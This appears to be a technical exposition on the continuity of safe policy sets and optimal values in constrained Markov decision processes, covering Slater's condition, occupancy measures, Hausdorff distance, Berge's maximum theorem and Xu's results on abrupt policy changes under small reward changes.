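A redundant constraint can have the same effect. Danillidis, Goberna and colleagues, in *Stability in linear optimization under perturbations of the left-hand side coefficients*, give an example with two variables and four constraints:

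x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0, 2x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0.

The last constraint repeats the second, and the feasible set is the half-line x₁ = x₂ ≥ 0. If the last coefficient changes from −2 to −2(1 + ε), the last constraint becomes −2εx₁ ≥ 0 on the half-line, so only the origin remains. The objective is to minimise x₂, and the minimum is 0 before and after the change. A failure of lower hemicontinuity can therefore leave the best value unchanged, depending on the objective.

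### Slater's condition

A strictly safe policy meets every limit with room to spare, and Slater's condition is that such a policy exists. When costs are convex, meaning that the cost of a mixture of policies is at most the same mixture of their costs, one strictly safe policy is enough to prevent the collapse.

**Theorem.** Let X be a convex set of options and let

F(θ) = { x ∈ X : Cᵢ(x, θ) ≤ bᵢ(θ) for i = 1, …, k }.

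Suppose that each cost is convex in x at θ₀, that for each fixed x the costs and limits vary continuously with θ, and that some x̂ in X satisfies Cᵢ(x̂, θ₀) ≤ bᵢ(θ₀) − ζ for every i, where ζ > 0. Then F is lower hemicontinuous at θ₀.

*Proof.* Take any x in F(θ₀) and any open set U that contains it. For t between 0 and 1, mix a share t of the strictly safe option into x:

xₜ = (1 − t)x + t x̂.

By convexity,

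Cᵢ(xₜ, θ₀) ≤ (1 − t) Cᵢ(x, θ₀) + t Cᵢ(x̂, θ₀) ≤ bᵢ(θ₀) − tζ.

So xₜ is strictly safe for every t > 0. As t goes to zero, xₜ approaches x, so we can fix a t > 0 small enough that xₜ lies in U. The costs of this xₜ and the limits are continuous in θ, so xₜ remains safe for all θ close enough to θ₀. Hence F(θ) contains a point of U for all such θ.

In the three-action example, suppose the cost limit falls from 0.2 to 0.19. The policy that takes A with probability 0.2 is now unsafe. Always waiting has cost 0, so we can make the policy safe again by mixing in always waiting with a weight of 5 per cent. The new policy takes A with probability 0.19. If the only strictly safe policy had cost 0.18, it would need a weight of 50 per cent. The safe set can therefore move a lot when the Slater gap ζ is small, which is why ζ appears in the bounds on how much the best safe value can change.

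Oyama's more general condition for lower hemicontinuity requires strictly safe points arbitrarily close to every safe point, but it does not require convexity. The mixing argument is one way to find such points.

### The proof in occupancy measures

The theorem does not apply directly to the policies of an MDP, because expected cost is generally not convex in the policy. In the earlier two-step task, an accident requires a risky action at both steps. An agent that takes the risk only at the first step never has an accident, and neither does one that takes it only at the second. Averaging their action probabilities at each step gives a policy that takes each risk with probability ½ and has an accident with probability ¼.

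If the agent instead tosses a coin once, at the start, and follows one of the two policies throughout, it never has an accident. This averages the two policies' occupancy measures, and costs are linear in occupancy measures.

Let ω be the occupancy measure of any safe policy at θ₀, and ω̂ that of a strictly safe one. The polytope of occupancy measures is convex, so it contains

ωₜ = (1 − t)ω + t ω̂.

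Since each cost is linear,

Cᵢ(ωₜ) = (1 − t) Cᵢ(ω) + t Cᵢ(ω̂) ≤ bᵢ − tζ.

If the cost functions then change from cᵢ to cᵢ′ and the limits from bᵢ to bᵢ′, the mixture remains safe as long as

‖cᵢ′ − cᵢ‖/(1−γ) + |bᵢ′ − bᵢ| ≤ tζ for every i.

The total variation distance between ω and ωₜ is at most t. So every occupancy measure that is safe before the change has one nearby that is safe after it, and the distance between them goes to zero as the size of the change does.

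The flow equations define the polytope, and no occupancy measure can satisfy an equation with slack. This is not a problem when the transition probabilities are fixed, because the safety limits then apply within a fixed polytope. Bosch and Goberna study linear systems whose variable ranges over a fixed set, and give necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for upper and lower hemicontinuity of the feasible set. If the transition probabilities change, the polytope changes too, but one can keep the policy that belongs to ωₜ fixed. For γ < 1, its costs and occupancy measure depend continuously on the transition probabilities, so the policy remains safe after a small change.

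With infinite state spaces and undiscounted total rewards, an occupancy measure can be infinite, so *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes* (Dufour and Genadot, 2019) builds its convex problem from other variables. It still assumes that some policy lies in the interior of the safe set, a Slater-type condition it calls "rather weak". The condition is weak when limits are generous, but no policy satisfies it if costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, as in a rule that an accident must never happen.

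### States the policy never visits

To turn the mixture back into a policy, we divide ωₜ(s, a) by the total weight of state s. Writing ω(s) for the total weight of s under ω, this gives

πₜ(a|s) = [ (1 − t) ω(s) π(a|s) + t ω̂(s) π̂(a|s) ] / [ (1 − t) ω(s) + t ω̂(s) ].

If π visits s, then ω(s) > 0 and πₜ(a|s) approaches π(a|s) as t goes to zero. If π never visits s but π̂ does, the terms with ω(s) are zero, so πₜ equals π̂ at s for every positive t and does not approach π there. If neither policy visits s, the formula is zero divided by zero, and we can choose any behaviour at s.

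This can break lower hemicontinuity in the space of policies, even with a strictly safe policy. Suppose a cleaning robot stands in a corridor. It can stay there, at a cost of 1, or enter a room. Inside the room it can work carefully, at no cost, or carelessly, at a cost of 2. If it enters with probability q and would work carelessly with probability r, its expected cost is

(1 − q) + 2qr = 1 − q(1 − 2r).

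When the limit is 1, the policy with q = 0 and r = 1 is safe, because the robot never enters the room where it would be careless. Entering and working carefully costs 0, so Slater's condition holds with ζ = 1. If the limit drops to 1 − ε, a safe policy must satisfy q(1 − 2r) ≥ ε, which requires r < ½. So however small ε is, every safe policy differs from the original one by more than ½ in r, the robot's behaviour inside the room.

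There is no jump in occupancy measures. The old policy has the same occupancy measure as the policy with q = 0 and r = 0, and from there it is enough to raise q to ε. The large change is only in what the robot would have done in a room it never entered.

One solution is to state results for occupancy measures, which determine every return and cost. Another is to assume that the initial distribution μ gives every state positive probability. The flow equations then imply ω(s) ≥ (1−γ) μ(s) > 0, so dividing by ω(s) is continuous, and the feasible-policy correspondence itself is lower hemicontinuous whenever a strictly safe policy exists.

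### Isolated safe points

Without convexity, a strictly safe point may be no help to safe points elsewhere. Let x range over [−1, 3], with cost

C(x) = x²(2 − x)

and a limit of 0. The cost is zero at x = 0, positive at every other point below 2, and negative above 2. The safe set is therefore {0} ∪ [2, 3]. The point x = 3 is strictly safe, with a cost of −9. But if the limit drops to −ε, the point 0 becomes unsafe and the nearest safe point is slightly above 2. The mixing argument fails because the points between 0 and 2 are all unsafe. A small share t of the point 3 gives x = 3t, whose cost is 9t²(2 − 3t), and this is positive until t reaches ⅔.

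A ban on randomisation has the same effect. Suppose the limit in the three-action example is 1 and the agent may use only deterministic policies. Waiting and A are then both safe. If the limit drops to 0.99, only waiting is safe, and no deterministic policy near A can replace it. An agent that may randomise can still take A with probability 0.99.

When the costs are fixed and the limits can move in any direction, F is lower hemicontinuous exactly when every safe point is a limit of strictly safe points. This condition is sufficient because a strictly safe point remains safe when the limits move slightly. It is also necessary. If F is lower hemicontinuous, any safe point x is the limit of points xₙ that are safe when every limit is lowered by 1/n, and each xₙ is strictly safe under the original limits.

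In the early 1970s, operations researchers worked out conditions of this kind, usually calling correspondences "point-to-set maps". *Stability in Nonlinear Programming* (Evans and Gould, 1970) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a constraint set to be stable, without assuming that the constraint functions or the set are convex, and used them to derive a sufficient condition for the best value to vary continuously with the limits. *Extensions of the Evans-Gould Stability Theorems for Mathematical Programs* (Greenberg and Pierskalla, 1972) extended the conditions to changes in the constraint functions and to equality constraints. It also showed that strictly monotonic and positively homogeneous problems have the closure property that stability requires. Homogeneity helps because, if scaling x down reduces its cost by the same factor and the limit is positive, an x exactly at the limit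 becomes strictly safe when scaled down slightly. *Point-to-Set Maps in Mathematical Programming* (Hogan, 1973) cites Berge and Debreu alongside Evans and Gould, so by then the economic and engineering work were connected. Later, *Rates of Stability in Nonlinear Programming* gave conditions, with and without convexity, under which the feasible set moves at most in proportion to the change in the limits.

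The test assumes that the limits can be tightened. Daniilidis and colleagues instead study linear constraints a·x ≥ b in which only the coefficients a change. If the origin violates at least one constraint, the feasible set is lower hemicontinuous exactly when a strictly feasible point exists. If the origin satisfies every constraint, it does so for any coefficients, so the feasible set is never empty. Even then, lower hemicontinuity requires a strictly feasible point unless the origin is the only feasible point.

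Strict feasibility fails when some weighted average of the constraints reduces to 0 ≥ 0. In the half-line example, averaging x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 0. Danillidis and colleagues point out that this condition is easy to check, whereas looking for a strictly feasible point means solving another optimisation problem.

They also show that an unbounded feasible set can fail more severely. In one example, the feasible set is a half-line that starts at 1, and a change of size 1/k moves its starting point to k. As the change gets smaller, the feasible set moves off to infinity, and each original point eventually has no feasible point near it. A feasible set cannot move off to infinity in a compact policy space, because every sequence of safe policies there has a convergent subsequence.

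### Combining safety rules

Two safety rules can each be lower hemicontinuous even if their combination is not. Let x be the forward thrust of a boat, between −1 and 1, and y its sideways thrust. One rule forbids sideways thrust, so y = 0. The other requires the boat to compensate for a current by keeping y = θx. The first rule allows a fixed segment, and the second allows a segment that rotates about the origin as θ changes. Each rule is lower hemicontinuous on its own, but together they allow the whole segment when θ = 0 and only the origin for any other θ.

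If the first rule instead allows sideways thrust of less than δ in either direction, the problem disappears. For |θ| < δ, every forward thrust x between −1 and 1 is compatible with both rules. The relaxed rule works because it has an open graph, which means that if it allows a point at some parameter, it also allows all nearby points at all nearby parameters.

**Theorem.** If F₁ is lower hemicontinuous and F₂ has an open graph, then F₁ ∩ F₂ is lower hemicontinuous.

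*Proof.* Let π belong to F₁(θ₀) and F₂(θ₀), and let U be an open set that contains π. Since F₂ has an open graph, there is an open set W around π that lies inside F₂(θ) for all θ close to θ₀. The set U ∩ W is open and contains π, so by the lower hemicontinuity of F₁, F₁(θ) contains a point of U ∩ W for all θ close enough to θ₀. This point belongs to F₁(θ), F₂(θ) and U.

The strict constraint C(π, θ) < b(θ) has an open graph if C and b are continuous. The usual constraint, C(π, θ) ≤ b(θ), generally does not. Even so, if F₁ is lower hemicontinuous at θ₀, the set of policies that satisfy both F₁ and the usual constraint is also lower hemicontinuous there, provided that every such policy at θ₀ is a limit of policies in F₁(θ₀) that satisfy the strict constraint.

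Slater's condition must hold for all the rules jointly, so checking it for each rule separately is not enough. Suppose x ranges over [0, 1] and must satisfy x ≤ ½ and x ≥ ½ + θ. At θ = 0, the point x = 0 satisfies the first rule strictly, and x = 1 satisfies the second strictly. But only x = ½ satisfies both, and for any positive θ no point does. A designer who adds safety rules one at a time therefore has to check that a single policy still satisfies all of them strictly.

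### The consumer with no wealth

Economists met the same problem in the theory of demand. At prices p, a consumer with wealth w can afford the bundles of goods in the budget set

B(p, w) = { x ≥ 0 : p·x ≤ w }.

Oyama notes that this budget set is continuous when all prices and the consumer's wealth w are positive. Buying nothing then costs less than w, so Slater's condition holds. But suppose the consumer has no wealth and one good is free, with at most one unit available. The consumer can have any amount up to that unit. If the price rises above zero at all, the consumer can have none. This is the constraint θx ≤ 0 again, with θ as the price.

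In *Theory of Value*, Debreu avoids this problem by assuming that the consumer's wealth exceeds the cost of the cheapest bundle in the consumption set, the set of bundles on which the consumer could live. Buying the cheapest bundle then leaves some money over, and if the consumption set is convex, lower hemicontinuity follows by the mixing argument. This is a substantial assumption because it excludes people who can only just afford to survive. For them, a tiny rise in the price of food can leave no affordable bundle.

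### Sensitivity of constrained MDPs

In a constrained MDP, the discount factor can have the same effect as a price. Suppose an action absorbs 0.9 units of a pollutant now and releases 1 unit one step later. If the agent takes it with probability x at the start and never again, the discounted cost is

−0.9x + γx = (γ − 0.9)x.

With a limit of zero, every x is safe at γ = 0.9, but only x = 0 is safe at γ = 0.901. A result about continuity in the discount factor therefore needs conditions that exclude such cases.

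Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, give conditions under which the best value is continuous in the discount factor γ. They also show that the optimal value and policy for long-run average cost are limits of the discounted ones as γ approaches 1, which generalises a well-known result for MDPs without constraints. Their method is to write the problem as a linear program over occupancy measures, replace the discount factor, transition probabilities and costs with convergent sequences, and relate the resulting linear programs to the limiting one. They also show that the best value over a finite horizon converges to the infinite-horizon value as the horizon grows.

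Their results on small changes in transitions and costs matter for adaptive control, in which a controller estimates the system while running it. Each new estimate gives a slightly different constrained MDP, and the controller's policy is useful only if solutions of these problems approach a solution of the true one. Tidball, Lombardi and colleagues (2000), in *Continuity of optimal values and solutions for control of Markov chains*, also study the convergence of values and optimal policies in discounted problems with constraints. Zadorojniy and Shwartz introduce a method for studying how the optimal cost and policy respond to changes in the constraints.

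### Continuity and Hausdorff distance

A correspondence is continuous at θ₀ if it is both upper and lower hemicontinuous there. When its values are non-empty and compact, this means that the distance between its values at θ and θ₀ goes to zero as θ approaches θ₀, for a suitable measure of distance between sets.

The Hausdorff distance between two sets A and B is the smallest h such that every point of A lies within h of B and every point of B lies within h of A:

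H(A, B) = max { maxₐ dist(a, B), max_b dist(b, A) },

where a ranges over A, b ranges over B, and dist is the distance from a point to the nearest point of a set. Both parts are necessary. In the factory example, the only safe level for positive θ is 0, which also belongs to F(0) = [0, 1], so the distance from F(θ) to F(0) is zero. The distance in the other direction is 1, because the level x = 1 has no safe level closer to it than 0. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 1 for every positive θ.

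**Theorem.** If F has non-empty compact values, then F is continuous at θ₀ if and only if H(F(θ), F(θ₀)) → 0 as θ → θ₀.

*Proof.* For a compact F(θ₀), upper hemicontinuity is equivalent to every policy in F(θ) lying within ε of F(θ₀) once θ is close enough to θ₀. It remains to show that lower hemicontinuity is equivalent to every policy in F(θ₀) lying within ε of F(θ) once θ is close enough. If this holds for every ε, then for any π in F(θ₀), the nearest policies in F(θ) converge to π, and F is lower hemicontinuous. Conversely, suppose F is lower hemicontinuous. Since F(θ₀) is compact, finitely many balls of radius ε/2, centred at policies in F(θ₀), cover it. For θ close enough to θ₀, the set F(θ) contains a policy in each of these balls. Every policy in F(θ₀) is in one of the balls, so it lies within ε of a policy in F(θ).

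Without compactness, the equivalence can fail, as it does for Ciccarone's open intervals (θ, θ + 1).

In the three-action example, lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.19 moves the safe set by a Hausdorff distance of 0.01. Every policy in the new set was already safe, so this is the distance from the new set to the farthest old policy, which takes A with probability 0.2. More generally, in a finite constrained MDP whose costs and limits vary continuously, the set of safe occupancy measures is continuous wherever a strictly safe policy exists.

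Hausdorff distance can also bound the difference between the best values of two safe sets. Suppose that moving a policy by at most h changes its objective value by at most κ. If two compact safe sets are within Hausdorff distance h, then for the best policy in either set, the other set contains a policy that is at most κ worse, so the two best values differ by at most κ. *Stability of the optimal values under small perturbations of the constraint set* (Reem, Reich and De Pierro, 2019) proves a general form of this result for uniformly continuous objectives on any metric space, and extends it to distances that are asymmetric or negative.

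## The maximum theorem: what a continuous safe set guarantees

By Berge's maximum theorem, if the safe set and the objective both vary continuously, the best safe value does too. The set of best safe policies is then upper hemicontinuous, but it need not be continuous.

### Statement and proof

**Theorem (Berge).** Suppose that F(θ) is non-empty and compact for every θ, that F is continuous at θ₀, and that J(π, θ) is continuous in π and θ together. Then V is continuous at θ₀, and S is upper hemicontinuous at θ₀ with non-empty compact values.

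The claim about the values of S does not depend on how F varies, because a continuous objective attains its maximum on a compact set, and the policies that attain it form a closed, and therefore compact, subset. *Continuity of Parametric Optima for Possibly Discontinuous Functions and Noncompact Decision Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Kraemer, 2021) points out that the other claims come from separate results with different hypotheses.

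We say V jumps down at θ₀ if there are an ε > 0 and parameters θₙ → θ₀ with V(θₙ) ≥ V(θ₀) + ε for every n. It jumps up at θ₀ if instead V(θₙ) ≤ V(θ₀) − ε for every n. V is continuous at θ₀ if it does neither.

*V does not jump down if F is upper hemicontinuous with compact values.* Let θₙ → θ₀, and let πₙ be a best safe policy at θₙ. By the sequential definition of upper hemicontinuity, some subsequence of the πₙ converges to a policy π in F(θ₀). Along this subsequence,

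V(θₙ) = J(πₙ, θₙ) → J(π, θ₀) ≤ V(θ₀),

so the values V(θₙ) cannot all exceed V(θ₀) by a fixed amount.

*V does not jump up if F is lower hemicontinuous.* Let θₙ → θ₀, and let π be a best safe policy at θ₀. Lower hemicontinuity gives policies πₙ ∈ F(θₙ), for all large n, with πₙ → π. Then

V(θₙ) ≥ J(πₙ, θₙ) → J(π, θ₀) = V(θ₀),

so the values V(θₙ) cannot all fall short of V(θ₀) by a fixed amount.

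*S is upper hemicontinuous if F has both properties.* Let θₙ → θ₀ and πₙ ∈ S(θₙ). Each πₙ belongs to F(θₙ), so by the upper hemicontinuity of F, a subsequence converges to some π in F(θ₀). Along this subsequence, J(πₙ, θₙ) converges to J(π, θ₀) because J is continuous. It also converges to V(θ₀), because J(πₙ, θₙ) = V(θₙ) and V(θₙ) converges to V(θ₀). Hence J(π, θ₀) = V(θ₀), and π belongs to S(θ₀). S therefore satisfies the sequential definition of upper hemicontinuity.

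The results about V also hold when the objective is only semicontinuous. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 10. Berge’s maximum theorem*, proves these semicontinuous versions for arbitrary topological spaces, using open sets instead of sequences.

| Conclusion at θ₀ | Needed from F | Needed from J |
|---|---|---|
| V does not jump down | upper hemicontinuous, compact values | upper semicontinuous |
| V does not jump up | lower hemicontinuous | lower semicontinuous |
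| S is upper hemicontinuous | continuous, compact values | continuous |

Ciccarone proves the theorem in the opposite order, first showing that S is upper hemicontinuous and then deriving the continuity of V from that. To show that the limit policy π is optimal, he compares it with an arbitrary policy ρ in F(θ₀). By lower hemicontinuity, ρ is the limit of policies ρₙ that are safe at θₙ. Each πₙ does at least as well as ρₙ, so in the limit π does at least as well as ρ.

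### Applying the theorem to constrained MDPs

In a finite constrained MDP, the bound on how much a cost can change also applies to the return, so J is jointly continuous in policy and parameter whenever the reward varies continuously. Suppose the costs and limits also vary continuously, the transition probabilities are fixed, and a strictly safe policy exists at θ₀. Then the set of safe occupancy measures is continuous at θ₀. By the maximum theorem, V is continuous and the set of best safe occupancy measures is upper hemicontinuous at θ₀.

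The set of safe policies may still fail to be lower hemicontinuous, as it did for the cleaning robot in the corridor because of its behaviour in a room it never entered. The conclusions hold anyway. V is the same whether we maximise over policies or over occupancy measures, so it is continuous. The proof that S is upper hemicontinuous uses the lower hemicontinuity of F only to show that V does not jump up, which the continuity of V already guarantees. Since the set of safe policies is upper hemicontinuous with compact values, the set of best safe policies is also upper hemicontinuous.

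If only the reward changes, F is constant and therefore continuous, even if no strictly safe policy exists. In this case there is also an explicit bound on the change in V. Write V(r) for the best safe value under the reward r, and let π be a best safe policy for r. Then

V(r) = J(π, r) ≤ J(π, r′) + ‖r − r′‖/(1−γ) ≤ V(r′) + ‖r − r′‖/(1−γ).

Exchanging r and r′ gives the same bound in the other direction, so

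|V(r) − V(r′)| ≤ ‖r − r′‖/(1−γ).

The best safe policy has no comparable bound.

### What goes wrong without each hypothesis

**Without lower hemicontinuity.** Lower hemicontinuity is the only hypothesis that fails in the factory example, where the safe levels satisfy θx ≤ 0 and the profit is x. The best safe value falls from 1 to 0 as θ becomes positive, and so does the best level, since S(0) = {1} but S(θ) = {0} for every positive θ. The new optimum is at distance 1 from the old one however small θ is, so S is not upper hemicontinuous at 0.

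In the three-action example, the best safe value falls from 0 to −∞ when the cost limit goes below 0, because no policy is then safe.

**Without upper hemicontinuity.** Torres (2014), in *The Theorem of the Maximum*, gives an example that we can read as a tracking problem. A device should move to a position x as close as possible to a target θ, so the objective is

J(x, θ) = 1 − (x − θ)².

The device can reach any position within distance 1 of the target θ, except when θ = 1, where it has to stay at 0. So F(θ) = [θ − 1, θ + 1] for θ ≠ 1, and F(1) = {0}. F is lower hemicontinuous at 1 because the intervals for nearby targets contain points close to 0. It is not upper hemicontinuous there because those intervals also contain points far from 0. The device reaches every target except 1, so V(θ) = 1 for θ ≠ 1 but V(1) = 0. The best position is θ when θ ≠ 1 and 0 when θ = 1, so S is not upper hemicontinuous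 at 1 either.

**Without compact values.** Suppose a contractor can produce any amount x ≥ 0 and receives θ per unit, up to a total payment of 1. With θ ≥ 0, the objective is

J(x, θ) = min(θx, 1).

The set of permitted amounts is always [0, ∞), so F is continuous. At θ = 0 the contractor earns nothing. At θ = 0.001, producing 1,000 units earns the full payment. V is 1 for every positive θ but drops to 0 at θ = 0. The proof fails because the optimal amounts are at least 1/θ, so they grow without bound as θ approaches 0 and have no convergent subsequence.

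If the contractor can produce at most M units, the permitted set is compact and V(θ) = min(θM, 1), which is continuous. But when M is 1,000, V rises from 0 to 1 as θ goes from 0 to 0.001. The maximum theorem guarantees that V is continuous but doesn't limit how steep it can be.

**Without joint continuity of the objective.** It is not enough for J to be continuous in the policy for each parameter and in the parameter for each policy. Let x and θ range over [0, 1], and let

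J(x, θ) = 2θx / (θ² + x²), with J(0, 0) = 0.

J is continuous in each variable when the other is fixed. But at θ = 0, J is 0 for every x, while for any positive θ the choice x = θ gives J = 1. V therefore drops from 1 to 0 at θ = 0, even though F(θ) = [0, 1] is constant and compact. As θ approaches 0, the value of each fixed x tends to 0, but the best x changes with θ and its value stays at 1.

Berge's text seems to have been unclear about this hypothesis. According to Wilkins, Berge originally stated the theorem for an objective that is continuous on the space of options, but began the proof by noting that the objective is continuous in parameter and option together.

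### What upper hemicontinuity of the optimal set guarantees

Because S(θ₀) is compact, upper hemicontinuity means that for every ε > 0, every policy in S(θ) lies within ε of some policy in S(θ₀) when θ is close enough to θ₀. An engineer who optimises for a slightly wrong reward therefore gets a policy close to one optimal for the correct reward. Since J is continuous, that policy also earns a return close to V(θ₀) under the correct reward.

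The converse can fail, because a policy in S(θ₀) may have no policy of S(θ) near it, however close θ is to θ₀. Wilkins illustrates this by maximising ux + vy over the square with corners (±1, ±1). If u = 0 and v = 1, every point of the top edge is optimal. If u rises to 0.001, only the corner (1, 1) remains optimal. That corner belongs to the top edge, as upper hemicontinuity requires. But the previously optimal corner (−1, 1) is now at distance 2 from the only optimum. The return of an MDP is a linear function on a polytope of occupancy measures, so its optimal set can shrink from an edge to a corner in the same way. The chosen policy then jumps if the optimiser had picked a point that is no longer optimal.

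The theorem also does not guarantee that a policy close to the best one is safe. If a crane may lift at most θ tonnes and heavier loads are better, the best load is θ. This load is unique and varies continuously with the limit, but choosing a load based on any overestimate of θ still overloads the crane.

### A unique best policy

When S(θ₀) contains only one policy, the guarantee becomes as strong as ordinary continuity.

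**Corollary.** Suppose the hypotheses of the maximum theorem hold and S(θ₀) = {π*}. Then every selection from S is continuous at θ₀.

*Proof.* Let σ be a selection, so that σ(θ) ∈ S(θ) for every θ, and let ε > 0. By upper hemicontinuity, every policy in S(θ), including σ(θ), lies within ε of π* once θ is close enough to θ₀.

The optimiser can break ties at nearby parameters in any way, even at random, because all the policies tied for best there are close to π*.

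An MDP often has several best safe policies that differ only in states they never visit. If the best safe occupancy measure ω is unique, the corollary applies to occupancy measures, and the policy varies continuously in every state that ω visits.

If F(θ₀) is convex and the objective is strictly concave, there cannot be more than one best safe policy. An objective is strictly concave if its value halfway between any two different policies is higher than the average of their values, and similarly for other mixtures. If two different policies in F(θ₀) were both optimal, the policy halfway between them would be safe, because F(θ₀) is convex, and better than either, which is impossible. Ciccarone notes that if F is also convex-valued and the objective is strictly concave at every parameter, the best choice is a continuous function of the parameter.

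Suppose a factory chooses a level x in [0, 1]. If its profit is the linear function θx, the best level is 0 for negative θ and 1 for positive θ, so a change in θ from −0.01 to 0.01 moves the best level from 0 to 1. If its profit is the strictly concave function θx − x², the best level is 0 for negative θ and θ/2 for θ between 0 and 2, so the same change moves the best level only from 0 to 0.005.

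Without concavity, there may be no continuous selection. In another of Torres's examples, x ranges over [−θ, θ] with θ ≥ 0, and the objective is x³ − x². This function is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, positive above 1, and negative everywhere else. The best choice is therefore 0 for θ < 1, either 0 or 1 at θ = 1, and θ for θ > 1. All the hypotheses of the maximum theorem hold, and V is continuous, equal to 0 up to θ = 1 and θ³ − θ² afterwards. But the best choice jumps from 0 to 1 at θ = 1, whichever way we break the tie.

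Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so it is not strictly concave unless only one occupancy measure is safe. It can still have a unique maximum at a corner of the polytope. If it doesn't, the designer has to add a strictly concave term to make the maximum unique, which is one purpose of entropy regularisation.

Optimisers usually stop before they reach the exact maximum, and uniqueness helps there too. Ciccarone states that, for a strictly quasi-concave objective on a convex compact set, any choice whose value is close enough to the maximum is close to the best choice. How close the value has to be depends on the shape of the objective. If J(x) = −x⁴, for example, the best choice is 0, but an optimiser that stops within 0.0001 of the maximum value may choose a point 0.1 away.

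### From a reward to an optimal policy: Xu's results

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies this theory to MDPs without safety limits, to explain why language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes change their behaviour abruptly after a small change in the reward. The paper assumes that the states and actions form compact metric spaces, that the reward is continuous, and that the expected value of any continuous function of the next state varies continuously with the current state and action. Every finite MDP satisfies these assumptions.

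Xu divides the problem into three steps, from the reward to the optimal action values, from these values to the set of optimal actions, and from that set to a policy. The optimal action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In a finite MDP it satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

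where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

**Action values.** Xu's Proposition 2.4, which he describes as a standard result, bounds the change in the action values. Let Q and Q′ be the optimal action values for the rewards r and r′, and let D be the largest difference between them over all states and actions. If two functions differ by at most D everywhere, their maxima also differ by at most D. Subtracting the two Bellman equations therefore gives

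D ≤ ‖r − r′‖ + γD, and so D ≤ ‖r − r′‖/(1−γ).

No smaller bound holds in general, because adding a constant c to every reward changes every action value by exactly c/(1−γ).

**Optimal actions.** Xu proves in Lemma 2.5 that the set of actions maximising Q(s, a) in a given state is non-empty, compact and upper hemicontinuous in the reward. This is the maximum theorem with the reward as the parameter and the whole action space as the permitted set. The objective is jointly continuous by Proposition 2.4, since Q(s, a) is continuous in the action and a small change in the reward changes it only a little.

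Xu's proof of the lemma shows only that the correspondence has a closed graph, which is equivalent to upper hemicontinuity with closed values because the action space is compact. The lemma's wording could suggest a stronger result, because it describes the correspondence as upper hemicontinuous into the space of compact sets of actions with the Hausdorff metric topology. Continuity in that metric would also require lower hemicontinuity, which fails in general. For example, if two actions tie for the highest reward and the reward of one rises by any positive amount, the set of optimal actions loses the other, and the Hausdorff distance between the old and new sets equals the distance between the two actions. Xu notes in the remark after the lemma that lower hemicontinuity does not follow.

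By Theorem 2.7, if every state has a unique optimal action for all rewards in some neighbourhood of the reward r₀, then the optimal policy is continuous at r₀. This means that if rewards rₙ converge to r₀, the optimal action in each state under rₙ converges to the optimal action in that state under r₀.

By the corollary above, uniqueness at r₀ alone is enough for continuity at r₀. The difference matters when the actions form a continuum. Consider a single decision with actions in [−1, 1] and the reward r₀(a) = −|a|, for which 0 is the only optimal action. The reward −max(|a|, ε) differs from r₀ by at most ε, but makes every action between −ε and ε optimal. So no neighbourhood of r₀ satisfies the hypothesis of Theorem 2.7. Even so, every selection is continuous at r₀. If a reward r is within η of r₀ and a is optimal for it, then

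−|a| ≥ r(a) − η ≥ r(0) − η ≥ −2η,

so |a| ≤ 2η.

In a finite MDP, uniqueness at r₀ already implies uniqueness nearby. Let g be the smallest gap, over all states, between the value of the best action and that of the second best. A reward change of size ‖r − r₀‖ alters the difference between two action values by at most 2‖r − r₀‖/(1−γ). The optimal policy therefore stays exactly the same as long as

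‖r − r₀‖ < g(1−γ)/2.

At γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, the reward can change by almost 0.0005 in every state and action without affecting the optimal policy. The margin is small because small changes in reward add up over a long horizon.

The conclusion of Theorem 2.7 can also be strengthened when there are infinitely many states. As stated, it allows the actions to converge at very different speeds in different states, but under Xu's assumptions they converge uniformly. If they did not, there would be some ε > 0, rewards rₙ → r₀ and states sₙ at which the optimal actions for rₙ and r₀ stayed at least ε apart. By compactness, a subsequence of these states and actions would converge, and the limit state would have two different optimal actions under r₀.

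Xu's framework directly covers safety rules that forbid certain actions in certain states of a finite MDP. Such a rule only changes the set of actions over which each maximum is taken, so the same proofs apply. A limit on total expected cost does not fit as directly, because whether an action is allowed in one state depends on how much cost the policy incurs elsewhere. The best safe policy may also have to randomise between actions, so one cannot find it by maximising Q separately in each state. For such limits, one has to apply the maximum theorem to whole policies or occupancy measures.

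### More general versions

The hypotheses of the maximum theorem are sufficient but not necessary. If the factory's profit is 1 − x instead of x, the best level is 0, which is safe for every θ. The value is then always 1, although the set of safe levels still collapses when θ becomes positive.

Feinberg and colleagues build on Tian and Zhou's necessary and sufficient condition for V not to jump up at θ₀. For maximisation, the condition is that for every policy π in F(θ₀) and every number c below J(π, θ₀), each parameter close enough to θ₀ has a safe policy with an objective value above c. Lower hemicontinuity provides a replacement close to π, whereas this condition requires only a replacement that is almost as good, however different it may be. In the factory with profit 1 − x, level 0 can replace every other level.

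Feinberg and colleagues also drop the requirement that the permitted sets be compact, and replace it with a condition on the objective. In simple cases, the condition is that for every compact set of parameters K and every number c, the pairs (θ, x) with θ in K, x in F(θ) and J(x, θ) ≥ c form a compact set. This keeps good choices bounded. The tracking objective 1 − (x − θ)² satisfies the condition even if x can be any real number, because positions far from the target score badly. The contractor's payment min(θx, 1) violates it, because the contractor needs at least 1/(2θ) units to earn ½, and this amount grows without bound as θ approaches 0. One of their applications is inventory control, where a model may not limit the size of an order.

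Feinberg and colleagues also allow discontinuous objectives. In one of their examples, restated for maximisation, x and θ range over [0, 1], and the objective is 1 if x − θ is irrational and 0 if it is rational. This objective is discontinuous everywhere, but V is constant at 1 because for every θ some x makes the difference irrational. They mention reinforcement learning as one reason to care about continuous values, because many algorithms approximate the value function with a neural network, and neural networks can approximate continuous functions efficiently.

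If F(θ) is convex and J is concave in the policy, any mixture of two best safe policies is also a best safe policy, so S(θ) is convex. A constrained MDP meets both conditions when policies are represented by their occupancy measures. If only the cost limits vary, V is also a concave function of those limits, because the average of an occupancy measure that is safe under the limits b and one that is safe under b′ is safe under the average of the two limits, and its return is the average of their returns.

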